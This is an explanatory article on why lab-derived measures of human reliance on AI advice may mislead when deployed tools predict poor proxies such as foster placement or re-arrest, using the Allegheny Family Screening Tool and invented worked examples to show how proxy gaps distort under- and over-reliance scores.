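# Why measures of reliance on AI developed in lab studies may not carry over to deployments that predict a poor proxy

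## What reliance measures count, and why the label matters

In research on human–computer interaction, reliance on AI means that the person making the final decision acts on a model's advice. Loan officers, judges and child welfare workers, among others, now receive such advice. People rely appropriately when they follow correct advice and reject wrong advice, and many experiments try to measure how often they do. To measure this, researchers need a label that shows which advice was correct, and they usually take it from the same column of data that the model was trained to predict.

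This is harmless for many lab tasks, but less clearly so at the child abuse hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 they have had a risk score from a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The score runs from 1 to 20 and estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven years old, the software shows "low-risk protocol" and sets the default decision to "screen out", meaning no investigation. Supervisors regularly override this default.

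Suppose a worker takes a call about such a family, hears something worrying, and persuades the supervisor to override the tool. An investigation opens, and no child goes into foster care in the next two years. Was the override under-reliance?

By the usual definition, the worker rejected correct advice, because the tool predicted no placement and none followed. But the same record fits several different histories. The family may have been fine all along, and the investigation a needless intrusion. The children may have been in danger until the visit brought help that ended it. Or the harm may have continued without ever reaching a judge. The worker rejected good advice only if the family was fine, and the placement record doesn't show which of these happened.

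### The usual experiment

In the standard design, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used this design with about 200 people recruited online, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The labels were about as reliable as labels can be, because crowd workers had written the fake reviews to order.

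This design yields six measures. Below, H is the person's first answer, A is the advice, D is the final decision and Y is the label, and we assume only two possible answers.

- **Agreement rate**, P(D = A): the share of final decisions that match the advice.
- **Switching rate**, P(D = A | H ≠ A): among cases where the first answer and the advice differ, the share in which the person moves to the advice.
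- **Under-reliance rate**, P(D ≠ A | A = Y): the share of correct advice that the person rejects.
- **Over-reliance rate**, P(D = A | A ≠ Y): the share of wrong advice that the person follows.
- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)**, P(D = A | H ≠ Y, A = Y): among cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice, the share in which the person switches.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)**, P(D = H | H = Y, A ≠ Y): among cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice, the share in which the person stays put.

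Agreement and switching are label-free measures, meaning a researcher can calculate them without using Y or knowing who was right. The other four measures all depend on Y.

Each of the three steps can be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, lists them side by side. The table shows what each combination counts as.

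| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Verdict on the final answer | Place in RAIR or RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | None |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | None |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Lowers RAIR |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Raises RAIR |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Lowers RSR |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Raises RSR |
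| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | None |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | None |

Schemmer and colleagues leave four rows out of RAIR and RSR on purpose. If a person and the model gave the same answer from the start and the person stuck to it, nobody can tell whether the advice did anything. If the person then abandons an answer that the model had just confirmed, it is doubtful that "reliance" is the word for what happened. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same four remaining outcomes and gives the same warning about cases of initial agreement. (Both works also confine the term "over-reliance" to cases where the first answer and the advice differ. The table uses the wider sense.)

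The choice of denominator affects how serious under-reliance looks. Suppose a person receives 60 pieces of correct advice and had already reached the same answer in 50 of those cases. In the other 10, the person switches to the advice four times. If the person keeps the 50 shared answers, the under-reliance rate is 6 in 60, or 10%, which sounds fine. RAIR counts only the 10 cases of initial disagreement, so it is 4 in 10, or 40%. In the hotel experiment, participants who saw advice without explanations had a RAIR of about 30% and an RSR of about 72%. Schemmer and colleagues interpreted that RAIR as severe under-reliance, which is fair for fake reviews because somebody knows who wrote each one.

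Measures that need a label are the most common in the field. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 13 reported over-reliance, 10 RAIR, 9 RSR and 8 under-reliance. This partly reflects how they chose the studies, since they excluded any that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Their reason is fair, because a switching rate of 40% could describe a careful person or a gullible one.

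Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the case-by-case verdicts on other grounds. The verdict is the same whether the advice was slightly or far more likely to be right than the person's own answer, though rejecting it is a much bigger mistake in the second case. They also point to a contradiction in published results: when people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little, yet by the case-by-case count, most of the loss in several studies came from people accepting wrong advice. They instead compare people's "reliance level", another name for the switching rate, with that of an ideal decision-maker who picks whichever answer, the person's or the model's, has the better expected payoff.

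This repairs the statistics, but the right amount of reliance still depends on the label, because the payoff depends on the ground truth. In the example Guo and colleagues use to explain their method, participants predict whether a defendant will be re-arrested, and re-arrest is the ground truth.

### What the decision-maker cares about and what the data hold

A judge deciding whether to release someone before trial worries about danger to the public, and re-arrest is one imperfect sign of that danger. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) provides notation for the difference. The true outcome, Y\*, is what the decision-maker is trying to predict or prevent, and often no dataset contains it. The proxy, Y, is the recorded event that the tool predicts instead. X is the information available to the tool, such as case files and lending histories, Z is the information available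 only to the human, such as the tone of a phone call, and D is the decision.

Z gives the human an advantage, but the tool has an advantage in processing X. Before Allegheny had its tool, hotline workers could open all the records on a family but had no efficient way to make sense of them, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. So a worker may disagree with a score because of Z, because of parts of X that the worker never got to, or because the worker is judging something different from what the tool predicts. Only the last reason involves the difference between Y and Y\*.

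The proxy gap is the difference between a label and the outcome it stands in for. If both are yes-or-no events, the simplest measure of the gap is the share of cases in which they differ, P(Y ≠ Y\*). The gap is close to zero for hotel reviews written to order. In the fields where institutions use these tools, nobody can calculate it directly, because the records don't include the outcome.

In lending, the true outcome is creditworthiness and the proxy is loan default, but a borrower who handles money responsibly can still default after a natural disaster. In pretrial release, re-arrest is the proxy for danger and a missed court date is the proxy for flight. Police make unwarranted arrests and fail to detect crimes, so re-arrest can overstate or understate danger. A defendant can also miss a hearing by mixing up the date rather than by fleeing.

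Child welfare has the best-documented proxy of the three, mostly because the Allegheny tool's developers wrote frankly about it. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) concede in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that true rates of maltreatment are very difficult and perhaps impossible to determine, so they predict events that the child protection system itself produces. In the first version, one model predicted placement outside the home within two years, and another predicted whether a family that the hotline had screened out would be reported again in that time. Workers saw the higher of the two scores. The second version dropped the re-referral model. Custody disputes, in which people phone repeatedly about the same matter, could produce high scores on it, and it over-represented Black children. It also added nothing to the placement model when the developers compared scores with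 hospital records of injuries.

Placement evidently carries some information about harm to children, but it is hard to say how much from that comparison. Children in the tool's high-risk group had 1.46 times the odds of a later hospital encounter for an abusive injury, compared with other referred children. The developers used cancer as a check, since a score that tracks maltreatment should not predict it. Across all children, the association with cancer was too weak to distinguish from none, which they took as reassurance. Among non-Black children, however, the odds ratio was 1.68 for cancer, clearly above 1, and 1.60 for abusive injury. Vaithianathan and colleagues themselves call it a valid concern that such a model may be predicting the system's response instead of the underlying risk.

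Allegheny County omits that caution from its public page on the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, where it describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". A reader would mistake the proxy for the true outcome, and would presumably judge a worker's overrides on that basis.

### The claim

In a short workshop paper, *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022) observe that lab studies ask people to predict things like house prices, the nutrients in a plate of food, or the type of forest in an image. Existing reliance measures use the recorded outcome, Y, to define a correct decision. The label has little error in these lab tasks, and they warn that measures developed on them "may fail to generalize when deployed in real world settings" with a wider gap between Y and the outcome of interest, Y\*.

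The hotline case is close to one of their own examples. A worker opens an investigation despite a low score, and the investigation averts abuse. Because no removal follows, the measure classifies the worker as relying too little on the tool. They also describe the opposite error, in which the worker and the proxy both flag a family that was never at risk and the evaluation may record appropriate reliance. Two of the causes they list arise from earlier decisions. A decision can change the outcome (an intervention effect), and some outcomes exist only for people who received a particular decision (selective labels).

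In a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, people imagine a tool that predicts the proxy perfectly and consider what worries remain. Guerdan and colleagues take it up in their 2023 paper from earlier work on the Allegheny tool. Advice from such a tool always equals the proxy, Y, so over-reliance is impossible by definition and every override counts as under-reliance, even one that saves a child from serious harm. A model that predicts Y better doesn't fix this problem and only makes the worker's overrides look more clearly wrong.

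The 2022 paper presents an argument with no new data, and it claims only that the measures may not carry over. One of its main examples is less clear than the hotline. Judges often release young defendants whom a tool rates as high-risk, because they think youth reduces culpability. Guerdan and colleagues treat culpability as part of the "risk to society" that a judge is estimating. It seems at least as natural to say that the judge accepts the risk estimate but also cares about something else. In that case, the problem is a competing aim, which a better label would not remove. Either way, the measure would count against the judge. The practical danger the paper identifies also remains, because an institution that sees a high under-reliance rate may press its staff to follow a tool aimed at the wrong target.

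### Wrong scores and changed behaviour

A reliance measure can fail to carry over from the lab in two ways. The first is a measurement failure, in which people behave at the hotline exactly as they would in the lab, but the score is wrong because the label is wrong. A researcher with a better label could correct the score using the same log of decisions.

The second failure concerns behaviour. People may treat advice differently when they know or sense that the tool predicts something other than what they care about. If they do, a finding from hotel reviews can mislead even when every label is perfect. Rescoring cannot fix this, so someone has to observe people working with a tool that predicts a poor proxy. Measures that need no label, such as the switching rate, avoid the first failure but not the second, because people who switch 30% of the time in one setting may not do so in another.

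It isn't clear which way behaviour should shift. Guerdan and colleagues suggest in the workshop paper that people facing a misaligned tool might disengage and over-rely on it, but observations of child welfare staff point more towards discounting. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores and disregarded those in the middle. When their decisions differed from the scores, they attributed the difference to the tool's emphasis on historical data and its lack of context, and they were unlikely to change their minds. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that hotline workers were less likely to follow a score when the one displayed had been miscalculated, which suggests that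 they distinguished between good and bad scores more than they distrusted all of them. Neither result isolates the proxy as the cause, because caseworkers' complaints about missing context are about Z, and a miscalculated score is wrong even as a prediction of placement.

The two failures can also occur together and look like one. If workers come to distrust a poor proxy and override it more often, the under-reliance rate rises. Part of that rise is a real change in their behavior, and part may be sound decisions that the label marks as errors. The rate alone can't show how large each part is.

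## How a proxy gap changes the scores

The examples below show how far off a reliance score can be when only the label is wrong. They use a yes/no task and keep the person's behaviour fixed while changing what counts as the right answer. The numbers are invented to make the mechanism easy to follow and are not estimates for any real hotline or court.

### From true rates to measured rates

Let u be a person's true under-reliance rate, the share of truly right advice they override, and let o be their true over-reliance rate, the share of truly wrong advice they follow. Advice is "truly right" if it agrees with the true outcome, Y\*.

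A researcher who has only the proxy, Y, can see neither rate. What the researcher can do is collect all the advice that matches the proxy and count how much of it the person overrode. But some of that advice is wrong about the true outcome. Call that share p. The person overrides the truly right part at rate u and the truly wrong part at rate 1 − o, which gives:

**Measured under-reliance = (1 − p)u + p(1 − o)**

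For over-reliance, the researcher collects the advice that differs from the proxy and counts how much of it the person followed. Some of this advice is right about the true outcome, because with only two possible answers, advice that disagrees with a mistaken label must be correct. Call that share q. The person follows the truly wrong part at rate o and the truly right part at rate 1 − u:

**Measured over-reliance = (1 − q)o + q(1 − u)**

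Both formulas assume that how often a person overrides advice depends only on whether the advice is truly right. Someone who overrides 70% of truly wrong advice must therefore override 70% of it whether or not the advice matches the proxy. This strong assumption fails for one of the two experts below.

Measured under-reliance can be rewritten as u + p(1 − u − o), and measured over-reliance as o + q(1 − u − o). The term 1 − u − o is the person's override rate on truly wrong advice minus their override rate on truly right advice, so it measures how well they tell the two apart. It is zero for someone who overrides at random, so a poor proxy doesn't change their scores. It is 1 for a perfect judge, whose measured error rates are p and q instead of zero. The better people are at telling right advice from wrong, the more a poor proxy raises their measured error rates.

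### A thousand cases

Suppose a tool gives advice on 1,000 cases and matches the recorded label in 800. An expert, Tess, overrides 10% of truly right advice and 70% of truly wrong advice.

If the label is the true outcome, Tess overrides 80 of the 800 correct pieces of advice and follows 60 of the 200 wrong ones. Her under-reliance rate is 10% and her over-reliance rate is 30%. Her final decisions are right in 720 + 140 = 860 cases, or 86%, compared with 80% for the tool alone.

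Now suppose the label is a proxy that differs from the true outcome in 20% of cases, both when the advice matches the label and when it doesn't. Then p and q are both 20%. A gap of this size is plausible, at least for labels that come from expert judgment. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) cites disagreement between expert labellers of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in remote sensing. Nobody knows how often foster placement or re-arrest differs from the outcome it stands in for.

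The cases now fall into four groups. The last column belongs to a second expert, Paul, who comes in later.

| Advice and the proxy | Advice and the true outcome | Cases | Tess overrides | Paul overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | 640 | 64 | 64 |
| Match | Differ | 160 | 112 | 16 |
| Differ | Match | 40 | 4 | 28 |
| Differ | Differ | 160 | 112 | 112 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 292 | 220 |

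Of the 800 pieces of advice that match the proxy, Tess overrides 64 + 112 = 176, so her measured under-reliance is 22%. Of the 200 that differ from it, she follows 84, so her measured over-reliance is 42%. Her final decisions agree with the proxy in 740 cases, or 74%, which is worse than the tool's 80%. Anyone judging by this record would conclude that Tess makes decisions less accurate than the tool would alone, and might reasonably propose automating her job.

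Judged by the true outcome, the tool is right in only 680 cases and Tess is right in 836. She is almost 16 percentage points more accurate than the tool, but in the evaluation she scores 6 points lower than the tool.

Any proxy gap above 10% makes Tess look less accurate than the tool. Her measured accuracy starts at 86% and falls by 0.6 points for each point of proxy gap, so at a gap of 10% she appears to tie with the tool at 80%. At that gap, her true accuracy is 84.8% and the tool's is 74%.

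Tess's two override rates are the same in both versions, but her total number of overrides rises from 220 to 292 because more of the advice is now truly wrong. An institution that tracked only the total would wrongly conclude that she had become more stubborn.

The distortion depends on where the mismatches fall as well as on the size of the gap. Suppose the tool has learned all of the proxy's mistakes, so that all 200 mismatches are among the 800 cases in which the advice matches the proxy. Then p is 25% and q is zero, and Tess scores 25% for under-reliance and an accurate 30% for over-reliance. At the opposite and much less likely extreme, the tool is always truly right, and the proxy is wrong whenever they disagree. Tess then scores an accurate 10% for under-reliance and 90% for over-reliance. Her measured final accuracy is 74% in all three versions. So a researcher who knew the overall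 gap could correct her accuracy, but would need p and q separately to solve the formulas for her true reliance rates.

### RAIR is more fragile than RSR

RAIR and RSR use only the cases in which the person's first answer differs from the advice. When there are only two possible answers, exactly one of the two is right in each case, so a wrong label reverses which one is scored as correct. A case in which the person should have kept their first answer is then counted as one in which they should have switched.

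Let r and s be the true RAIR and RSR. Among disagreements in which the advice matches the proxy, let p′ be the share in which the advice is truly wrong. Among those in which it differs from the proxy, let q′ be the share in which it is truly right. On the same assumption as before, now applied to switching:

**Measured RAIR = (1 − p′)r + p′(1 − s)**

**Measured RSR = (1 − q′)s + q′(1 − r)**

These look just like the earlier pair, but p′ can be far larger than p. Suppose Tess's first answers are truly right in 80% of cases, whatever the tool advises, and she never changes an answer that matches the tool's advice. Her override rates then imply a true RAIR of 50% and a true RSR of 87.5%.

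The advice matches the proxy in 800 cases. It is truly right in 640 of these and truly wrong in 160. Tess initially disagrees with the advice in 128 cases of each kind, so half of the 256 cases that count toward RAIR are ones in which she should keep her own answer, even though the proxy gap is only 20%. She switches in 64 of the cases where the advice is right and 16 of those where it is wrong, so her measured RAIR is 80 in 256, or 31%. RSR falls only from 87.5% to 85%, because few of the cases that count toward it are mislabelled.

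This happens because a good expert tends to disagree with a tool when the tool is truly wrong. Restricting the measure to disagreements therefore concentrates the mislabelled cases in RAIR, although the restriction is sensible when the label is accurate. As a result, a low RAIR is weaker evidence of under-reliance in a deployment than in a lab.

Participants in the hotel-review experiment, by contrast, could hardly tell correct advice from wrong advice. Their RAIR and RSR imply that they switched to correct advice about 30% of the time and to wrong advice about 28% of the time. If a random fifth of the correct advice had been labeled as wrong, and a random fifth of the wrong advice as correct, their scores would have changed by less than a percentage point. An experiment with participants like these could easily make reliance measures seem robust to bad labels.

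### An expert who predicts the record

Paul has the same job as Tess but has learned to predict the proxy. Perhaps he finds out which families ended up with a placement but not which children came to harm. He overrides 10% of the advice that matches the proxy and 70% of the advice that doesn't.

His measured scores are 10% and 30% however large the gap is, and his measured accuracy is 86%. With a 20% gap, he overrides 92 of the 680 pieces of advice that are truly right (13.5%) and follows 192 of the 320 that are truly wrong (60%).

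| | Tool alone | Tess | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance, measured | – | 22% | 10% |
| Under-reliance, true | – | 10% | 13.5% |
| Over-reliance, measured | – | 42% | 30% |
| Over-reliance, true | – | 30% | 60% |
| Accuracy, measured | 80% | 74% | 86% |
| Accuracy, true | 68% | 83.6% | 71.6% |

Paul appears 12 points more accurate than Tess but is actually 12 points less accurate. An organisation that used measured reliance to promote or train people would end up with more people like Paul.

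Statisticians who evaluate diagnostic tests know this pattern well. Foody explains that if a classifier and an imperfect reference make independent errors, the classifier usually looks less accurate than it is, while strongly correlated errors make it look more accurate. Of the 200 cases where the proxy is wrong, Tess shares its error in 52, the tool in 160 and Paul in 172. In one of Foody's simulations, a classifier no better than a coin toss scored relatively high on a popular accuracy metric because 30% of the reference labels were wrong and the classifier shared those errors.

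*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example closer to child welfare, because its reference test misses half of the true cases and raises no false alarms. A new test that detects 80% of true cases appears to detect 80% if the two tests err independently, but 96% if they tend to miss the same patients.

The tool's hidden mistakes can also increase quickly as label noise rises. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) reports the rate of model mistakes that a practitioner can't detect because the noisy label agrees with them, which is close to what p measures here. On an intensive-care dataset of 3,456 patients, that rate rose from 1.1% to 22.6% as label noise among positive cases went from 5% to 40%. At 40% noise, a model trained without accounting for the noise had a true error rate of 41%, while a practitioner would have expected about 28%.

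### A small check with real decisions

Real people presumably fall somewhere between Tess and Paul. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) offers a rare chance to check, because it scores the same human decisions against two sets of labels. In the study, 51 Hungarian high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis with help from a deliberately imperfect classifier. One set of labels came from the public repository that also supplied the classifier's training data, and the other came from a panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents.

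The panel graded 23 of the images as indeterminate and contradicted the public label on five of the other 27 (19%). Across those 27 images, over-reliance made up 11.4% of all decisions under the public labels and 7.8% under the panel's. As a share of wrong advice, over-reliance was about 44% under the public labels and about 35% under the panel's. Under-reliance, as a share of correct advice, was about 15% under both.

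These counts allow a rough test of the formulas, with the panel as the truth and the public labels as the proxy. The classifier matched the public label on 20 images, and the panel thought it wrong on two of them, so p is 10%. It didn't match on seven, and the panel thought it right on three of those, so q is 43%. The formulas predict measured over-reliance of 57% and measured under-reliance of 20%. The actual figures were 44% and 15%, so the formulas got the direction right for over-reliance but greatly overstated the distortion in both rates.

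The assumption about overrides failed. Students followed 85% of the advice that the panel considered right, but only 66% of it on the three disputed images. They overrode 65% of the advice that the panel considered wrong, but only 50% on the other two. Disputed images are probably hard, and people are worse at telling right advice from wrong on hard images. If the same holds for child welfare or bail, the distortion for someone like Tess would be smaller than the worked example suggests.

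Five images are very few, though, and the panel's grades aren't ground truth either. Before discussion, its three readers agreed only slightly better than chance on the five-grade scale. Baltay and colleagues conclude that the results depended on which of two expert standards was used, and they don't claim that one standard corrected the other.

Their data also suggest how a tool could turn a Tess into a Paul. Seeing the classifier's answer raised the students' agreement with the public labels by 7.7 percentage points on the 23 images that the panel couldn't classify, but by only 2.5 points on the other 27. The classifier had been trained on those labels, and it raised agreement with them most where they were most open to dispute.

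### Which decisions get the wrong verdict

The totals don't show which decisions the measure gets wrong. In their 2022 workshop paper, Guerdan and colleagues sort cases with a Venn diagram whose three circles contain the cases where the true outcome occurred (Y\* = 1), the proxy event occurred (Y = 1), and the human decided to act (D = 1). This produces seven regions, plus the cases outside every circle. Their descriptions of regions 1 to 4 are clear, but those of regions 5 to 7 contain misprinted symbols and use "over-reliance" for a disagreement between human and model, even though over-reliance by definition requires following the advice. The verdicts in the table are therefore derived from the three values, with the hotline as the example.

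| Region | Serious harm (Y\*) | Placement (Y) | Investigation (D) | Verdict by the proxy | Verdict by the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Yes | No | No | Sound | Mistake |
| R2 | Yes | Yes | No | Mistake | Mistake |
| R3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sound | Sound |
| R4 | Yes | No | Yes | Mistake | Sound |
| R6 | No | Yes | Yes | Sound | Mistake |
| R5 or R7: placement only | No | Yes | No | Mistake | Sound |
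| R5 or R7: investigation only | No | No | Yes | Mistake | Mistake |
| Outside all circles | No | No | No | Sound | Sound |

Scoring decisions against the proxy gives the wrong result in exactly the four rows where the proxy differs from the true outcome. In a yes/no task, every decision is either correct or incorrect, so a wrong label always means that a correct decision is scored as incorrect, or the reverse.

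Whether a mistake counts as under-reliance or over-reliance depends on the tool's advice, which the diagram doesn't show. In R4, the worker investigates a child who is in danger and no placement follows. If the tool had advised screening the call out, the decision counts as under-reliance, which is the case that worries Guerdan and colleagues. If the tool had also flagged the family, the decision counts as over-reliance, even though worker and tool were both right about the harm. In the worked example, 112 of Tess's sound decisions count as under-reliance and another 36 as over-reliance, while 52 of her real mistakes count as appropriate. Paul has only 28 sound decisions marked as mistakes, but 172 mistakes marked as sound.

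An evaluator sees Y and D but not Y\*, so the eight rows fall into four pairs, and the two rows in each pair look the same. In every pair, one verdict is correct and the other is wrong. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that encouraging people to trust the tool may help in cases like R2, where the proxy picks up harm that the human missed. That seems right in principle, but in the records R2 looks the same as the placement of a child who faced no serious harm, where the worker was right not to act.

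### How much people rely and how well

One response to the trouble with reliance scores is to separate the amount of reliance from its quality. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, do this for settings in which people see the advice straight away and never record a first answer. They start from two identities:

- Tool accuracy = correct advice followed + correct advice overridden
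- Final accuracy = correct advice followed + wrong advice overridden

For a given tool, the share of its advice that people follow determines the range of accuracy they can reach. If a tool is right 70% of the time and people follow 70% of its advice, their final accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%, depending on which advice they follow. Schoeffer and colleagues define a quality score, Q, as the position of their accuracy within that range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top.

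Their hypothetical example shows why this helps. With a tool that is 70% accurate, people start out following half of the advice and getting 50% of decisions right. One explanation leads them to follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. Another leads them to follow 90%, but all the advice they override is correct. Both explanations raise accuracy to 60%, so they would look equally good in a study that reported only accuracy.

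The agreement rate, the share of advice a person follows, can be computed without labels, but judging whether it is too high or too low requires them. Schoeffer and colleagues call it under-reliance when people follow the advice less often than the tool is right, and over-reliance when they follow it more often. Tess follows 70.8% of the advice. She under-relies if the tool is scored against the proxy, where it is right 80% of the time, but slightly over-relies if it is scored against the true outcome, where it is right 68% of the time.

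The quality score, Q, also changes. Measured against the proxy, the final accuracy of someone who follows as much advice as Tess could be between 50.8% and 90.8%, so her 74% gives a Q of 0.58. Measured against the true outcome, the range is 38.8% to 97.2%, and her 83.6% gives a Q of 0.77. Paul's Q falls from 0.70 to 0.58, so the two experts' ranking on quality reverses, as it did on accuracy. The formula for Q includes the tool's accuracy, which depends on the label, although Schoeffer and colleagues describe Q as unaffected by that accuracy and therefore suitable for comparing studies.

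### The ideal decision-maker needs a label too

The framework of Guo and colleagues, which replaces case-by-case verdicts with an ideal decision-maker, looks like the most promising candidate for escaping the problem. This ideal decision-maker sees the case and both answers, and knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information. Guo and colleagues compare four payoffs:

- **Baseline:** the payoff from always using the person's answer or always using the tool's, whichever is better on average.
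- **Benchmark:** the ideal decision-maker's payoff from choosing between the two answers case by case.
- **Mis-reliant benchmark:** the best payoff that the ideal decision-maker could get if forced to side with the tool exactly as often as the real person does.
- **Behavioural performance:** the payoff that the real person gets.

The *reliance loss* is the drop from the benchmark to the mis-reliant benchmark, which comes from siding with the tool too often or too rarely. The *discrimination loss* is the remaining drop to the real person's payoff, which comes from siding with the tool in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, so a loss of 1 equals the whole benefit of combining person and tool.

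This split is useful because the two losses have different remedies. Someone with a large reliance loss may need to know how accurate the tool is overall, while someone with a large discrimination loss needs help telling its good advice from its bad.

Another invented example shows how a proxy affects the split. A hotline worker's own answer differs from the tool's in 100 cases, and each correct decision earns one point. The worker can tell the three types of case apart.

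| Type of case | Cases | Tool right by the proxy | Tool right by the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, informative family file | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| Type of harm that rarely reaches a judge | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Nearly empty file | 20 | 5 | 5 |

A worker who sides with the tool only when the file is informative earns 36 + 30 + 15 = 81 points when scored by the true outcome. The ideal decision-maker would do the same, so there is no loss of either kind.

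When decisions are scored by the proxy, the ideal decision-maker also sides with the tool on cases of the harm that rarely reaches a judge, and earns 81 points with a reliance level of 80%. The worker has a reliance level of 40% and earns 61 points. Nobody could earn more than 61 while siding with the tool in only 40% of cases, so the discrimination loss is zero and all 20 missing points count as under-reliance in the framework. The baseline is 71 points, 10 below the ideal, so the reliance loss is 20 / 10 = 2, twice the entire benefit of combining person and tool. A manager with this result would tell the worker to trust the tool more. If the worker complied, the number of truly correct decisions would fall from 81 to 61.

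Anyone who had the true outcome could put it into the same equations, so the mathematics isn't at fault. Guo and colleagues mention that researchers may assume a different payoff from the one participants have in mind. But the ideal decision-maker always maximises the payoff that the researcher wrote down, and the framework cannot show whether the worker is pursuing another one.

How much a proxy gap matters depends on the task, as Guo and colleagues' re-analysis of three published experiments shows. One experiment used questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Participants sided with the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this lowered their performance only slightly, and Guo and colleagues traced most of the loss to siding with it on the wrong questions. LSAT questions have an answer key, so the label gives no reason to doubt that diagnosis. Another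 experiment asked people to predict re-arrest, and reliance came closer to the ideal when participants made their own prediction before seeing the AI's. But that ideal is defined for predicting arrests, and a judge who cares about danger to the public may have good reason to rely on the same advice more, or less.

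## When past decisions, hidden information and other aims shape the record

The decisions of Tess and Paul, the two invented experts, had no effect on the labels used to score them, but the decisions of judges, loan officers and hotline workers can affect what gets recorded. An investigation may prevent the harm that the label is meant to record, and if a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out whether that defendant would have returned to court.

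### Where the labels come from

Guerdan and colleagues (2023) draw this as a causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one variable influences another. The case file (X) influences both the tool's prediction and the human's decision (D), while the information that only the human has (Z) influences only the decision. The true outcome (Y\*) leads to the proxy (Y) through a "measurement model", the usually unstated rule by which a developer lets a recorded event stand in for the outcome. The decision also influences both Y\* and Y. The lines joining X and Z to the outcomes have no arrowheads because the direction of influence varies. For example, a patient's medical history may contribute to a disease or result from it.

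Tasks without the arrow from D to the outcomes are *decision-independent*. In one experiment that Guerdan and colleagues discuss, people estimated numbers of jellybeans with an algorithm's help, and their estimates did not affect how many there were. Bail, loans and investigations are *decision-dependent*, because the decision affects what happens next or what anyone can observe of it.

Decision-dependent tasks require predicting what will happen if a particular decision is made. A hotline worker deciding whether to investigate wants to know what will happen if nobody steps in, and a loan officer wants to know what will happen if the bank lends the money. Guerdan and colleagues call these problems *selective intervention* and *selective opportunity*, respectively. In both, the data show what happened under only one of the possible decisions.

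This split doesn't quite match the one between lab and workplace. Ratings of how "toxic" an online comment is are decision-independent, yet they vary with who does the rating. Some lab experiments, meanwhile, use outcomes that depend on past decisions, such as those that ask online participants to predict whether real defendants were re-arrested. The participants can't affect the answer, but judges already have, since only released defendants have a re-arrest record to predict. Every case in the experiment has a known answer because defendants without one were left out.

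The 2023 paper names five biases that can make the recorded label differ from the outcome people care about. Measurement error can occur in either kind of task. Intervention effects, selective labels, selection bias and confounding can occur only when the decision affects the outcomes.

### Measurement error that falls unevenly

Measurement error is the ordinary gap between a proxy and the outcome it stands for. Guerdan and colleagues regard uniform random error as the mildest kind, because a model can still learn an unbiased estimate from labels that contain it. Error is a bigger problem when the proxy misses real harm more often than it raises false alarms, or the reverse, and a bigger problem still when the error rate differs between groups of people.

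Suppose police arrest members of one group more readily than others for the same conduct. Re-arrest rates then overstate the danger from that group. A judge who knows this, and releases more of the group's members than the tool advises, will have a higher under-reliance rate for that group than for others. An auditor who compared the judge's scores across groups could easily mistake the correction for favouritism.

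### When the decision changes the outcome

The effect of an intervention can distort a reliance score even if the record of harm is perfect. Suppose a tool advises "low risk, screen out" for 100 families. Of these, 60 will suffer serious harm if the hotline leaves them alone, but only 20 will if it investigates them. One worker overrides the tool and investigates all 100, while another follows it and investigates none.

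| | Investigates all 100 | Investigates none |
|---|---|---|
| Families harmed | 20 | 60 |
| Families not harmed | 80 | 40 |
| Scored as correct advice rejected | 80 | 0 |
| Scored as wrong advice followed | 0 | 60 |
| Decisions scored as right | 20 | 40 |
| Harms prevented | 40 | 0 |

The worker who investigates sees 80 families come to no harm, and the evaluation counts each case as a rejection of correct advice. In half of these cases, the advice looks correct only because the worker rejected it. This worker's accuracy is 20%, compared with 40% for the colleague who prevented no harm. Better investigations would lower the worker's accuracy further, to zero if they prevented every harm.

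The worker did under-rely on the tool to some extent. If investigations never cause harm, 40 of the families would have been fine anyway, so the tool was right about them and the worker intruded on them unnecessarily. On that assumption, the worker rejected correct advice 40 times instead of 80. But the totals would be the same if investigations prevented 45 harms and caused five, and no one could tell the two cases apart from a log of decisions and outcomes.

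The tool's bad advice may have the same origin. Suppose workers in earlier years investigated every family of this kind. Their files show harm in 20 of 100 cases, so a model trained on them estimates the risk at 20% and advises screening out. If staff follow that advice, harm in this group rises from 20 cases to 60. As Guerdan and colleagues explain in their workshop paper, people ask how likely harm is under the decision they are considering, whereas the model estimates how likely it is under past decisions. Such a model underestimates risk most for the families whom past investigations helped most.

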